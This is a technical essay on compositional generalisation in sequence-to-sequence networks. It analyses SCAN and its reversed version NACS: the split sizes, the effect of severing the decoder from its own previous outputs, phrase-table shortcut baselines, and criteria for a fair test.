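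The results supported the prediction about attention. Attention raised the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and in the twelfth the GRU already scored 100.0% without it. Some of the gains were small compared with the spread between runs, such as the GRU's rise from 53.4% to 59.1% on "turn left". On the same test, however, attention raised the simple recurrent network's score from 26.7% to 81.1%.

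### Why "turn left" is easier than "jump"

Every network in the table did far better on "turn left" than on "jump", except the simple one without attention, which did poorly on both. The two tests sound similar but require very different things.

The sizes of the tests already show some of this. Suppose that *k* of the 102 phrases contain the held-out command. Then *k* commands consist of one such phrase alone. Among the commands with "and" or "after", those that contain at least one such phrase number 2 × (102² − (102 − *k*)²). The command on its own stays in training, so the test has

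*k* + 2 × (102² − (102 − *k*)²) − 1

commands. For "turn left", *k* is only 3, which gives 3 + 1,206 − 1 = 1,208 commands. For "jump", *k* is 21, which gives 21 + 7,686 − 1 = 7,706. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) lists the same two totals for the published dataset.

The same kind of counting gives the other figures in this table, which ignores repeated copies of a training command.

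| | "Turn left" | "Jump" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases in the test that never occur in training | 2 | 20 |
| Test commands with no unseen phrase | 398 (33%) | 326 (4%) |
| Distinct training commands | 19,702 | 13,204 |
| Training commands whose output contains the held-out action | 13,147 | 1 |

The last row quantifies the contrast that Lake and Baroni thought decisive. LTURN appears in the correct output of two thirds of the training commands, while JUMP appears in the output of only one, regardless of how often the training set repeats that command.

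The splits also differ in how the words appear in training. In the "turn left" split, the training commands include "turn right" and "turn around left", and "left" follows all four verbs, as in "jump left". Both words therefore appear in many contexts, and a network has to learn little about their combination. In the "jump" split, "jump" appears in training only as a complete command.

One of the two new phrases, "turn left twice", translates to LTURN LTURN, the same as "turn opposite left", which stays in the training set. The other, "turn left thrice", is the only phrase with a translation that no training phrase shares.

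### What a decoder could wrongly learn from "turn left"

An accidental pattern in the training data may explain why all 45 errors of Lake and Baroni's network on this test involved plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". Apart from the output for "turn left" itself, every training output that ends in LTURN ends in an even number of them, since "turn opposite left" gives two and "turn around left" gives four. A decoder that learns this pattern may therefore continue after one or three LTURNs but stop after two.

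The examples that Lake and Baroni print fit this pattern. The network failed on "jump right and turn left", which ends in one LTURN, and succeeded on "jump right and turn left twice", which ends in two. It also succeeded on "turn left thrice and turn left", which looks harder but gives four in a row. Lake and Baroni don't list all 45 errors, and the network got many other commands with an odd number of LTURNs right, so the pattern can at most have made the difference in some cases. Still, it is a good example of the accidental regularities in the output that Bastings and colleagues expected a strong decoder to learn.

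### Did the weaker decoders generalise better?

Preventing the networks from seeing their own output raised the simple recurrent network's "turn left" score from 81.1% to 92.0% and the GRU's from 59.1% to 90.8%. Bastings and colleagues took this as confirmation that simpler models do better on SCAN. The LSTM's score fell from 83.8% to 57.6%, about the same as its score without attention.

None of these three differences is secure. A standard deviation of 16.8 over three runs means that the best and worst runs were roughly 30 to 40 points apart, and no difference on "turn left" is significant at the 5% level in a t-test on the published averages and spreads. Different settings might also explain the GRU's improvement. Lake and Baroni's best score on this test, 90.3%, came from an ordinary GRU with attention that had 100 hidden units and less dropout, so changing the settings was enough to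 reach the level that severing reached here.

Scores varied less between runs for the networks that could not see their own output, with standard deviations of 3.6 to 5.8, compared with 14.7 to 16.8 for those that could. The LSTM's low score is therefore unlikely to be due to one bad run.

On "jump", the results go against the prediction for the two stronger designs. The GRU fell from 12.5% to 0.7% and the LSTM from 9.7% to 0.8%. The simple recurrent network rose from 1.9% to 2.7%, well within its spread. A network that translated phrase by phrase, and so could join plain "jump" to any other familiar phrase, as in "jump and walk twice", would get 326 commands right, or 4.2%. All three severed networks scored below that. They had mastered the mix-and-match strategy for every phrase in the random split, but mostly failed to apply it to "jump", which they had seen on its own over a thousand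 times.

Hiding the previous action from the decoder leaves the other half of the problem unsolved. An ordinary decoder can learn to stop after writing JUMP, while one that cannot see its previous action can learn to stop after one step whenever the command contains "jump", which fits the training data just as well. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) notes that the training set is compatible with the grammar, but also with translating every command that contains "jump" as a single JUMP. The other verbs are evidence for the grammar only if the learner already treats "jump" as one of them.

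Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, add that the cautious reading is reasonable, because someone who has never met "jump" with an adverb could suppose that "jump twice" is not a valid sentence in this language. Their decoder also receives no previous outputs, but it scored far higher on "jump" than the 2018 networks with the same restriction, so the missing connection can't be what makes the test impossible.

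Their results also show that an average over a few runs can be misleading. Their network averaged 91.1% on "jump" over five runs. Over 25 runs, the average dropped to 78.4%, with a median of 91.0%, because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. They suggest that small differences in how a network encodes "jump" have large effects on longer commands. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) also reports large differences between five runs on SCAN for LSTMs and transformers, and finds that these differences shrink as the training set includes more basic verbs.

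Three runs are very few for a test like this. The supplement of the 2018 paper gives slightly different scores on plain "jump" in two tables. The ordinary simple network scores 1.9% in one and 3.5% in the other, and the LSTM scores 9.7% and 7.8%. The second table leaves 32 commands out of the test, but that would change a score by less than half a percentage point.

Across the length, "turn left" and "jump" tests, preventing networks from seeing their own output helped in four of nine comparisons and hurt in five. These results support the prediction for some designs on "turn left", but not as a general rule.

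### Adding a few combined "jump" commands

Bastings and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which the training set contains some combined "jump" commands, such as "jump around left thrice". They added between 1 and 32 of these commands and tested on all the combined "jump" commands outside the set of 32. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

| Network | 1 added | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
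|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, attention | 35.0 | 48.6 | 77.6 | 89.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Simple, severed | 29.5 | 53.3 | 82.4 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| GRU, attention | 58.2 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| GRU, severed | 70.9 | 61.3 | 83.5 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 40.2 | 37.7 | 50.3 | 62.2 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| LSTM, severed | 39.0 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 86.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

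Adding a single command to the training data raised the severed GRU's accuracy from 0.7% to 70.9%. The network evidently had most of what it needed to handle a new verb, but lacked evidence that "jump" was one. Lake and Baroni had argued from their version of the experiment that missing evidence about "jump" could not fully explain the failure, since their best overall network got only 4.1% right after seeing four combined commands. For networks with attention, the missing evidence seems to explain a large part of the failure.

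The rest of the curve fits Lake and Baroni's view better, because these networks still improve gradually, and most need eight or sixteen examples to get close to 99%. Scores with one or two added examples also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 14 points for the severed GRU. Part of that variation may come from which commands happened to be added, since a network can learn more from "jump around left thrice" than from "jump and walk".

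This experiment gives the best support for the idea that weaker decoders generalise better. With one or two additions the results were mixed, but with four or more the severed network beat the ordinary one in all twelve cases. With eight additions, severing cut the GRU's error rate from 12.0% to 1.0% and the LSTM's from 37.8% to 13.9%. Perhaps severing helps only once the commands are enough to determine how "jump" behaves. Before that, both kinds of decoder can fit the training data with the wrong rule. After that, the ordinary decoder can still go wrong by relying on the extra patterns in its own output.

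Without attention, the networks learned much less from the additions. Even with all 32, the GRU reached 42.4%, the LSTM 21.3% and the simple recurrent network 1.4%. The lack of attention does not fully explain these low scores, because Lake and Baroni's best overall network, an LSTM without attention, reached 89.9% under different training.

There are two sets of figures for Lake and Baroni's version. Bastings and colleagues report 4.1% for four additions, 15.3% for eight, 70.2% for sixteen and 89.9% for thirty-two, the same numbers as in an earlier version of Lake and Baroni's paper. The final version gives 38.3% for eight and 77.8% for sixteen, but these come from a different network, the one that had done best on plain "jump". The choice of figures matters most at eight additions, where the severed GRU's 99.0% can be compared with either 15.3% or 38.3%.

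### What the perfect score covers

In the 2018 follow-up, seven of the nine networks in the table scored 100.0% on the random split. On the length split and "jump", which had prompted Lake and Baroni's doubts, the best scores were 18.1% and 12.5% respectively. Later papers sometimes describe the 2018 result as if it applied to SCAN as a whole. Valvoda and colleagues, for example, write that an out-of-the-box model could "fully master the task".

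The original paper's wording is easy to misread. Bastings and colleagues write of "a perfect accuracy on SCAN" in a passage about the random split, but a reader who sees the phrase on its own will take it to mean the whole benchmark. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) more carefully reports that "degenerate architectures" perform well on some SCAN tasks. That description also covers the severed networks' high scores of 92.0% and 90.8% on "turn left", a test that does hold something out from training.

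## Why the design of the test let the shortcut through

A random split is the usual way to test a trained network, and it works well for measuring performance on examples similar to the training data. On SCAN, this test is easy to pass because all 20,910 commands are built from the same 102 phrases. Each command has one right answer, the score depends only on that answer, and the original experiments did not include a deliberately weakened network for comparison. Each of these choices was reasonable, but together they let a network reach 100% by joining familiar phrases.

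### How often each phrase occurs

The counting that gave the sizes of the held-out-word tests also gives the number of commands that contain any single phrase, such as "jump twice":

1 + 2 × (102² − 101²) = 407

The number of examples containing each phrase in a random sample grows in proportion to the sample's size. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of Lake and Baroni's best overall network at each sample size.

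| Share of commands in training | Number of commands | Commands with a given phrase | Phrases missing, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 209 | 4 | 1.7 | about 5% |
| 2% | 418 | 8 | 0.03 | about 54% |
| 4% | 836 | 16 | 0 | about 93% |
| 80% | 16,728 | 326 | 0 | 99.7% |

Lake and Baroni's own counts agree with this arithmetic, and they found only one test phrase missing from the 1% sample.

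A learner can exploit this coverage without knowing what any single word means. It stores the actions for each phrase in a table with 102 entries, such as these:

| Phrase | Stored actions |
|---|---|
| walk | WALK |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| look right thrice | RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK RTURN LOOK |

Once the learner has a table of phrases and their actions, it needs two rules. For "*x* and *y*" it writes the entry for *x* followed by the entry for *y*, and for "*x* after *y*" it writes the entry for *y* first. This learner gets every command in the random split right. It would do just as well if someone reassigned the actions so that "jump twice" meant RTURN WALK and "jump" meant LOOK, because it never uses the fact that the two phrases share a word.

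Even complete outputs appear in both the training and test sets. "Jump and walk" and "walk after jump" both produce JUMP WALK, and every two-phrase command has a counterpart with the same output. Because the training set contains 80% of the commands, it includes the counterparts of about four in five test commands. For these, the network has already been trained on the entire correct output as the answer to a different command.

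Coverage alone doesn't explain the accuracy figures, though. A table missing one of the 102 phrases would still get 98% of all commands right, while the network trained on the 1% sample got about 5%. One difficulty is that a small sample rarely shows a phrase by itself. Only about two of the 102 phrases occur alone in the 2% sample, compared with about 82 in the full training set, so the learner has to work out where the actions of one phrase end and those of the next begin. Lake and Baroni also kept the number of presentations at 100,000 for every sample size, so the network saw each command in the 1% sample almost 500 times, which makes it easy to memorise whole commands.

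The phrase table is also a useful baseline for the other splits. On the length split and "jump", the severed networks of 2018 scored lower than the table would. On "turn left", where the table would score about 33%, all of them did better, so they must have learned something about "turn left" beyond a list of whole phrases. The random split can't show this because the table and the network both score 100% there.

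### One right answer

Lake and Baroni deliberately gave each command a single correct action sequence, a property the older CommAI tasks lacked. This let them treat SCAN as an ordinary translation problem with clear right and wrong answers. They also made the turns LTURN and RTURN separate actions, because building the direction into the other actions would have made the rules much more complicated.

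Removing ambiguity from SCAN left no test item that can distinguish a network that uses its earlier output from one that ignores it. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* draws the general lesson from cases like this that compositionality is abstract, so testing it requires actual data, which always have other properties too. In SCAN, composition comes with an unusual lack of target-side dependencies.

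### What exact-match accuracy leaves out

Exact-match accuracy measures whether a network's output is entirely correct, but not how the network produced it. Errors can provide some of that information. Lake and Baroni, for instance, learned a good deal from their network's mistakes on "turn left", but a network that scores 100.0% makes no mistakes to study.

A perfect score also hides differences between networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, show this on COGS, a later dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. They trained transformers with three ways of scaling the numbers that represent words and positions. All three versions scored 100% on new sentences of familiar kinds, but they scored 78%, 62% and 80% on new kinds of sentence. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* reports the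 same thing on SCAN for transformers of different sizes. All of them were nearly perfect on the random split, but the larger ones tended to do worse on "jump".

### No weakened network for comparison

Lake and Baroni tested 180 architectures, but they never removed an ability from a network to check whether the test required it. Their weakest design, a simple recurrent network without attention, failed on the random split and did equally badly on its own training data. That result could easily mislead readers into thinking that the test needs a powerful network.

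However, Bastings and colleagues trained the same design differently and got it to solve most of the test. The simple networks' early failure therefore came from how they were trained, and is little evidence of how demanding the split is.

### From a score to an ability

How much a score should change anyone's mind depends on how likely that score would be without the ability. In terms of probability, with A for the ability and S for the score:

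P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

The last factor is the odds before the test, and the fraction in the middle is the weight of the evidence. On the random split, this fraction is close to 1. Most of the networks in the 2018 experiment scored perfectly there and still failed on "jump", so a network will probably score perfectly whether or not it can handle a new verb. A perfect score shows only that the network learned some procedure that is good enough for this test. A score near 100% on "jump" would be much stronger evidence, because the phrase table gets only 4%.

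Failure can also be evidence that a network lacks the ability, but only if a network with the ability would probably have passed. That condition isn't met if the researchers trained the network badly or the training data don't determine the right answer.

A low score may reflect bad training rather than a limit of the architecture. The first published transformer score on COGS was 35%, and Csordás and colleagues found that early stopping was responsible for much of the shortfall. The original code ended training when performance on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving, although performance on new kinds was still rising. Turning off early stopping in that code raised the score to 65%, and further configuration changes raised it to 81%. Bastings and colleagues chose their stopping points on SCAN in the same way, so some of their low scores may also understate what their models could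 learn.

Csordás and colleagues also separated two causes of failure on SCAN's length split. Transformers don't track word order by default, so they need a code for each token's position. Replacing codes for absolute position (first, second, third) with codes for the distance between tokens raised the median score on the standard length split from 0% to 20%. The researchers then allowed training sequences of up to 26 actions instead of 22. With this change, a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer scored 100% with distance codes, compared with 21% with absolute codes.

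The grammar explains why the better position code reached only 20% on the standard split. With a limit of 22 actions, 19.8% of the test commands consist entirely of phrases that occur in training. With a limit of 24, phrases such as "jump around left thrice" also occur in training, but only by themselves, and 12.5% of the test commands contain none of these phrases. The networks' median scores at these two limits were 20% and 12%. The position code seems to have caused only part of the failure, and the rest seems to have been another form of the "jump" problem, in which the networks could not combine a phrase that they had only seen alone.

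The second worry, about the data, applies most directly to "jump". Bastings and colleagues point out that nothing in the training set shows that "jump" is a verb. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* reports an experiment that narrows down what is missing, in which the meaning of "jump" was changed to WALK in both training and test. The word still occurred in training only on its own, but its action now also occurred in the outputs of 5,943 other training commands. With this change, a transformer scored almost perfectly.

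So a network can apply "twice" and "around left" to a word it has seen only in isolation, if the action is familiar. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" is so much easier. This task is also easier than the original, because "jump" has become a synonym of "walk" and the network only has to treat the two words alike. The original failure is still real, but it results from the combination of network, training method and training set, not from the architecture alone.

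### A formal criterion for a fair test

Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) wanted a way to tell whether a failure is due to the network or to the data. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, they describe a task as a tree. The leaves hold words, and each node above them has a function that combines the values of the nodes below. They define a very simple learner that keeps a lookup table for every node. During training, it receives the correct value at each node and stores which inputs led to which output. At test time, it looks up the value of each node in turn, working from the leaves to the top.

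They define a training set as fair if this learner masters the whole task from it. To guarantee that, the training data must include every function applied to each of its possible inputs at least once.

Their small example uses eight logical formulas. Each has the form "P implies Q", where P is true or false and Q is a truth value with either "not" or a word that changes nothing in front of it. Four formulas are enough for training:

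- true implies (unchanged) false;
- true implies not false;
- false implies not true;
- false implies (unchanged) true.

The training examples show "not" and the neutral word with both truth values, and "implies" with all four pairs of truth values. The learner can therefore work out "true implies not true", which it has never seen. It looks up "not true" and finds "false", then looks up "true implies false" and finds "false".

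Geiger and colleagues built a much larger task on the same principle. A network reads two sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not" and classifies whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The lookup learner solved the task perfectly from the 500,000 training examples. An LSTM got 98.4% of the training examples right but only 52.5% of the test examples. A network whose structure followed the tree, combining the two sentences piece by piece, reached 90.3% on the test. Missing data can't explain the LSTM's failure, because the lookup learner succeeded with the same data. The LSTM's size probably doesn't explain it either, since doubling the length of the word vectors made almost no difference. The failure is therefore strong evidence that the LSTM lacked an ability the task requires.

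The same argument does not work for SCAN. In the "jump" split, the lookup learner has no entry for "twice" applied to JUMP, so the split is unfair by this definition. But taken literally, the definition also rules out the random split. A lookup learner can only give answers stored at the top of its tree, and somewhat less than a fifth of the random split's test commands need an action sequence that no training command produces. Networks still score 100% on that split. The definition works for tasks with a few possible answers, such as true and false, but fits badly when the answer is a new sequence.

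*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* argues that the criterion is too strict for a different reason. Geiger and colleagues present it as sufficient for fairness but also call it a minimal requirement, which would make it necessary. The later paper accepts that the criterion is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. People can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met in that position, so it is reasonable to expect the same from a network that is supposed to generalise as people do.

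The paper also offers a looser version of the criterion, which allows a function to receive a new input if it has the same form as familiar ones. "Jump" has the same form as "walk", so the "jump" split would be fair under this version. The 2019 experiment with nonsense words also suggests that the split is fair, because volunteers correctly answered most of the items containing a colour word they had seen only by itself. By this human standard, failure on "jump" does count against the networks of 2018. They lacked the human preference for treating a new word like other words of its kind. The test can't show whether a similar network could acquire that preference from better data.

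### Checks that can expose a shortcut

Training a weakened baseline takes little effort and is often enough to show whether a test requires a particular ability. One retrains the network without that ability and sees whether the score drops. If it doesn't, the test doesn't require the ability, as the severed networks showed for SCAN's random split. In their own experiment, Geiger and colleagues included a baseline that averages the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order. It scored 54.0%, slightly more than the LSTM's 52.5% and clearly more than the 47.3% of an LSTM with attention. Guessing among three equally common answers would give 33%, so without the baseline one might have credited the LSTM with some grasp of how the sentences fit together.

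Csordás and colleagues recommend adding a second validation set whose items differ systematically from the training data, and using an even harder test set. Researchers could then compare networks on the kind of generalisation they care about without tuning them on the test set.

Both checks concern the test, so finding out what an intact network does requires looking at its internal states. Soulos and colleagues did this for a network that had passed the random split and found separate, replaceable parts for individual words, which the score alone could not have shown. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* uses a simpler measure, the distance between the learned vector for "jump" and the vectors for the other verbs. As the training data included more verbs, this distance shrank and accuracy on "jump" rose. The paper calls the smaller distance a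 possible reason for the improvement and leaves open why the vectors move closer. However, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* cites several studies in which networks had compositional representations and still failed to generalise.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to turn the idea into a single number. They start from the same notion of a homomorphism as Montague: the representation of a whole should follow from the representations of its parts. Let Φ(e) be the network's internal state for an expression *e*, such as "jump", and let *m* be a modifier, such as "twice". For each modifier they train a small auxiliary function Fₘ to predict the state for the combination from the state for *e*. The homomorphism error is the average squared distance between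 prediction and reality:

error = average of ‖Fₘ(Φ(e)) − Φ(m(e))‖²

A low error means "twice" changes the internal states of different verbs in a regular way, while a high error suggests that the network treats each combination as a separate case.

The researchers trained small transformers on a language modelled on SCAN, with verbs, "twice", "thrice" and "then". In the main experiment, the training commands contained at most two verbs and the test commands between five and twelve. The researchers also inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the averages for the different noise levels accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained the network to keep the error low by adding it to the training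 objective. The error fell, and accuracy on the longer commands improved by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023).

The second experiment is more interesting, because the correlation could arise simply from noise that harms both quantities. The correlation is also based on a drop of only about five percentage points, among networks that got more than half of the test wrong even without noise. Changing the depth from one layer to ten hardly affected either the error or the accuracy.

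A more serious problem lies in how An and Du define the state for a combination. They take it to be the average of the states for the verb and the modifier:

Φ(m(e)) = ½ (Φ(e) + Φ(m))

In the second experiment, the auxiliary function receives both of these states as input, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network has learned about "twice". The improvement in accuracy may be real, but it is unclear whether more compositional states caused it. An and Du also did not try the measure on a network that passes a test by joining stored phrases, so it is unknown whether a low error would rule out the shortcut that SCAN's random split allows.

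## NACS: translating actions back into commands

Bastings and colleagues built a second dataset, NACS (SCAN spelled backwards), by swapping the input and output of every SCAN example. The network reads a sequence of actions and has to write a command that produces it. NACS keeps SCAN's words, rules and splits, but nearly every action sequence has more than one correct command, and a network that doesn't take its own previous output as input may combine parts of different commands.

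### Where the dependencies come from

Bastings and colleagues write X for the command and Y for the actions. SCAN asks a network for p(Y | X), and NACS asks for p(X | Y), so X is now the output. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(X | Y) ∝ p(Y | X) · p(X)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right equals 1 if the command produces the actions and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor is the probability of the command before the actions are known. It is zero for strings that are not commands, such as "jump after twice", so it depends on the whole grammar of commands. SCAN lists every command once, so all commands are equally likely before the actions are known, and the correct commands for a given action sequence remain equally likely afterwards.

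The action sequence JUMP WALK has two correct commands, "jump and walk" and "walk after jump". The first word can be "jump" or "walk", the second "and" or "after", and the third "walk" or "jump". A network that chose the three words independently could write 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, only two of which are correct. "Jump after walk", for example, produces WALK JUMP, and "jump and jump" leaves out walking. Each word has one bit of uncertainty and so does the whole command, so the conditional total correlation is C = 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, compared with zero in SCAN.

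A decoder that conditions on its earlier words can freely choose only the first word here. If it starts with "jump", it must continue with "and walk", and if it starts with "walk", it must continue with "after jump".

### Sixteen ways to turn left five times

Bastings and colleagues also give a row of LTURNs as an example. Nine of the 102 phrases produce nothing but LTURN, and they vary in how many they produce:

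| Phrase | Alone | With "twice" | With "thrice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| turn opposite left | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| turn around left | 4 | 8 | 12 |

No single phrase produces five LTURNs, so a command for five must join two phrases whose counts are 1 + 4, 4 + 1, 2 + 3 or 3 + 2. There is one phrase for 1, two for 2, one for 3 and two for 4, so each sum can be written in two ways, which gives eight ordered pairs. Either "and" or "after" can join each pair, because the order of the phrases makes no difference when all the actions are the same. This makes 16 correct commands.

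The network has to track how many turns it has covered. After "turn around left", only one LTURN remains, so the command must end with "and turn left" or "after turn left". After "turn opposite left", three remain, so the network can add "twice" or continue with "and turn left thrice".

A severed network can't keep track of this, even if it always writes the most likely word. All 16 commands begin with "turn". The second word is "left" in ten of them, and the third is "left" in six, more than any other word. A severed network that had learned these proportions exactly would begin with "turn left left", which is not the start of any command.

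### Accepting any correct command

It would be unfair to mark "walk after jump" wrong because the test set happens to list "jump and walk". Bastings and colleagues therefore interpret the network's command by SCAN's rules and count it as correct if it produces the actions the network was given, so any of the 16 commands above would count. They call this back-mapping and also use it to decide when to stop training.

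The score depends heavily on which answers count as correct. In the "jump" test, "jump and walk" and "walk after jump" are both test items with the same input, so a network that gives one answer per input can match only one of them word for word. The same holds for every command with two phrases. If only the listed command counted, even an ideal network would score about 50%.

Back-mapping also means that a severed network could in theory score perfectly. If it always produced the same correct command for a given action sequence, for example by always preferring "and" to "after", the input would determine every word. But the training data contain "and" and "after" equally often, and training rewards a network for giving probability to both. The severed networks' scores on NACS therefore depend partly on how they were trained. Training them on a single command per action sequence would have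 shown how much of their difficulty came from the mixed examples, but Bastings and colleagues did not do this.

### Intact and severed networks

The networks were the same as in the SCAN experiment. The table gives accuracy on NACS in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Network | Random | "Turn left" held out | Length | "Jump" held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
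| Simple, no attention | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 26.4 ± 12.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Simple, attention | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 19.4 ± 0.7 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Simple, severed | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 1.0 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, no attention | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 47.5 ± 4.7 | 12.9 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, attention | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 55.9 ± 3.5 | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, severed | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
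| LSTM, no attention | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 42.9 ± 2.9 | 10.9 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 48.3 ± 1.7 | 17.1 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| LSTM, severed | 38.9 ± 0.9 | 17.2 ± 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

On the NACS random split, severing lowered accuracy by 39 points for the simple network, 49 for the GRU and 60 for the LSTM. All three severed networks had scored 100.0% on SCAN's random split. This contrast is the clearest evidence for the 2018 diagnosis. The spread between runs is at most 1.2 points, so the result is far more reliable than the differences on SCAN's "turn left" test.

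The reversal is sharpest for "turn left". The severed GRU scored 90.8% on SCAN, well above the intact GRU, but only 16.9% on NACS, where the intact GRU scored 55.9%.

On the length split, the simple network with attention scored higher on NACS than on SCAN (19.4% against 9.6%), as did the LSTM with attention (17.1% against 15.6%). This contradicts Bastings and colleagues' statement that accuracy is consistently lower on NACS. One likely reason for the higher scores is that the long side of each example is now the input. The network still has to read more actions than it ever read in training, but it never has to write more than nine words, and the training set already contains commands of that length. Stopping too early, which accounted for part of the failure on SCAN, is therefore much less of a problem.

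Unfamiliar phrases still limit the score on NACS, though slightly less than on SCAN. On SCAN's length split, a network that could only join phrases from the training set would score at most 19.8%. On NACS, two familiar phrases can sometimes replace an unfamiliar one. For instance, "jump around left twice and jump around left" produces the same 24 actions as "jump around left thrice". The grammar allows such a solution for 40 more test items, which raises the limit to 20.8%. The best network scored close to this limit.

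### "Jump" in reverse

Nearly every network scored zero on "jump". The highest average, 0.3% for the intact simple network, is well below the roughly 4% that a phrase table would get. The intact networks failed too, so the severed networks' zeros don't show whether access to earlier words matters.

Adding some combined "jump" commands to the training set revealed a difference. The table shows average accuracy (in per cent) on NACS for each number of added commands.

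| Network | 1 added | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, attention | 2.8 | 9.3 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Simple, severed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.9 |
| GRU, attention | 5.5 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 42.0 |
| GRU, severed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| LSTM, attention | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 21.8 | 34.2 |
| LSTM, severed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |

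On NACS, the intact network won all 18 comparisons, whereas on SCAN the severed network had won every comparison with four or more added commands. The intact networks also learned much more slowly on NACS than on SCAN, where each had reached at least 98.6% with 32 added commands.

Bastings and colleagues conclude that NACS favours more advanced networks that are better at capturing long-term dependencies in the output. They are right about the connection to earlier words, but not about the rest of the design. With 32 additions, the simple recurrent network scored 69.1%, far ahead of the GRU and the LSTM. It also did best on the length split and tied for first on the random split. A gated network clearly beat it only on "turn left".

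### The English–French experiment

Bastings and colleagues present NACS as more realistic than SCAN because real translation also has many correct answers and strong dependencies between output words. To support this, they repeated the small English–French experiment from the original SCAN paper, in both directions and with severed networks. They scored the translations with BLEU.

| Network | English to French | French to English |
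|---|---|---|
| Simple, attention | 29.1 | 34.9 |
| Simple, severed | 27.5 | 32.9 |
| GRU, attention | 32.1 | 37.5 |
| GRU, severed | 30.2 | 35.9 |
| LSTM, attention | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| LSTM, severed | 28.7 | 34.0 |

Severing lowered the score in all six comparisons, as it did on the random split of NACS, but by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The GRU kept 94% of its English-to-French score but only about half of its NACS score. This contrast is partly due to the measures, since BLEU gives credit for a partly correct translation, while a single wrong word usually ruins a NACS command. Still, a severed network translates these sentences passably, so they are weak evidence that real translation has dependencies as strong as those in NACS. Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss, but in transformers without a recurrent state.

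Bastings and colleagues also write that networks that do well on NACS do well in translation, with the GRU ahead of the other designs. This is true when intact networks are compared with severed ones, but it doesn't fit the ranking of the designs. The simple network matched or beat the GRU on most of NACS, yet it came last among the intact networks in translation.

They also repeated the test with the invented adjective "daxy". The intact GRU translated 70.8% of the eight new English sentences correctly, far more than the one in eight that Lake and Baroni had reported. Bastings and colleagues credit attention for much of this improvement. The severed GRU got 58.3%. With eight sentences and three runs, these percentages are 17 and 14 correct translations out of 24, a difference of three. From French to English, the scores were 54.2% and 45.8%, a difference of two translations.

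Results for the control word, the familiar adjective "tired", make the "daxy" scores harder to interpret. Lake and Baroni's network had no trouble with "tired", but in the 2018 follow-up the intact GRU translated only 62.5% of the "tired" sentences correctly from English to French and 33.3% from French to English, worse than its results with "daxy". The severed GRU scored 66.7% and 25.0%. If a familiar adjective is no easier than an invented one, many of the errors probably come from other words in the sentences, and the test is a weak measure of how well a network can use a new word.

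### A phrase table passes here too

The intact networks with attention scored between 99.1% and 99.8% on NACS's random split, but most of them got nothing right on "jump". A near-perfect score on the random split is therefore as weak a sign of compositional generalisation as it was on SCAN. It shows that the network can keep its output consistent with what it has already produced.

The table of 102 phrases that solves SCAN's random split also works in reverse. The learner first looks up the whole action sequence in the table. If it isn't there, the learner tries each split point until both halves are in the table, then joins the two corresponding phrases with "and". This method gets every item right. For networks, finding the boundary between the phrases is probably harder than reading "and" or "after" in a command, but the difficulty comes from the search and has little to do with new combinations.

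There is an even cruder method that works on NACS and fails on SCAN. If the random split of NACS is SCAN's split with the two sides exchanged, which is how Bastings and colleagues describe the dataset, "*a* and *b*" and its twin "*b* after *a*" now have the same input, and the twin of a test item is usually in training. Of the 16,728 training examples that TensorFlow lists, about 15,055 remain without the validation set, so the chance that a given twin is among them is

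15,055 / 20,909 ≈ 72%

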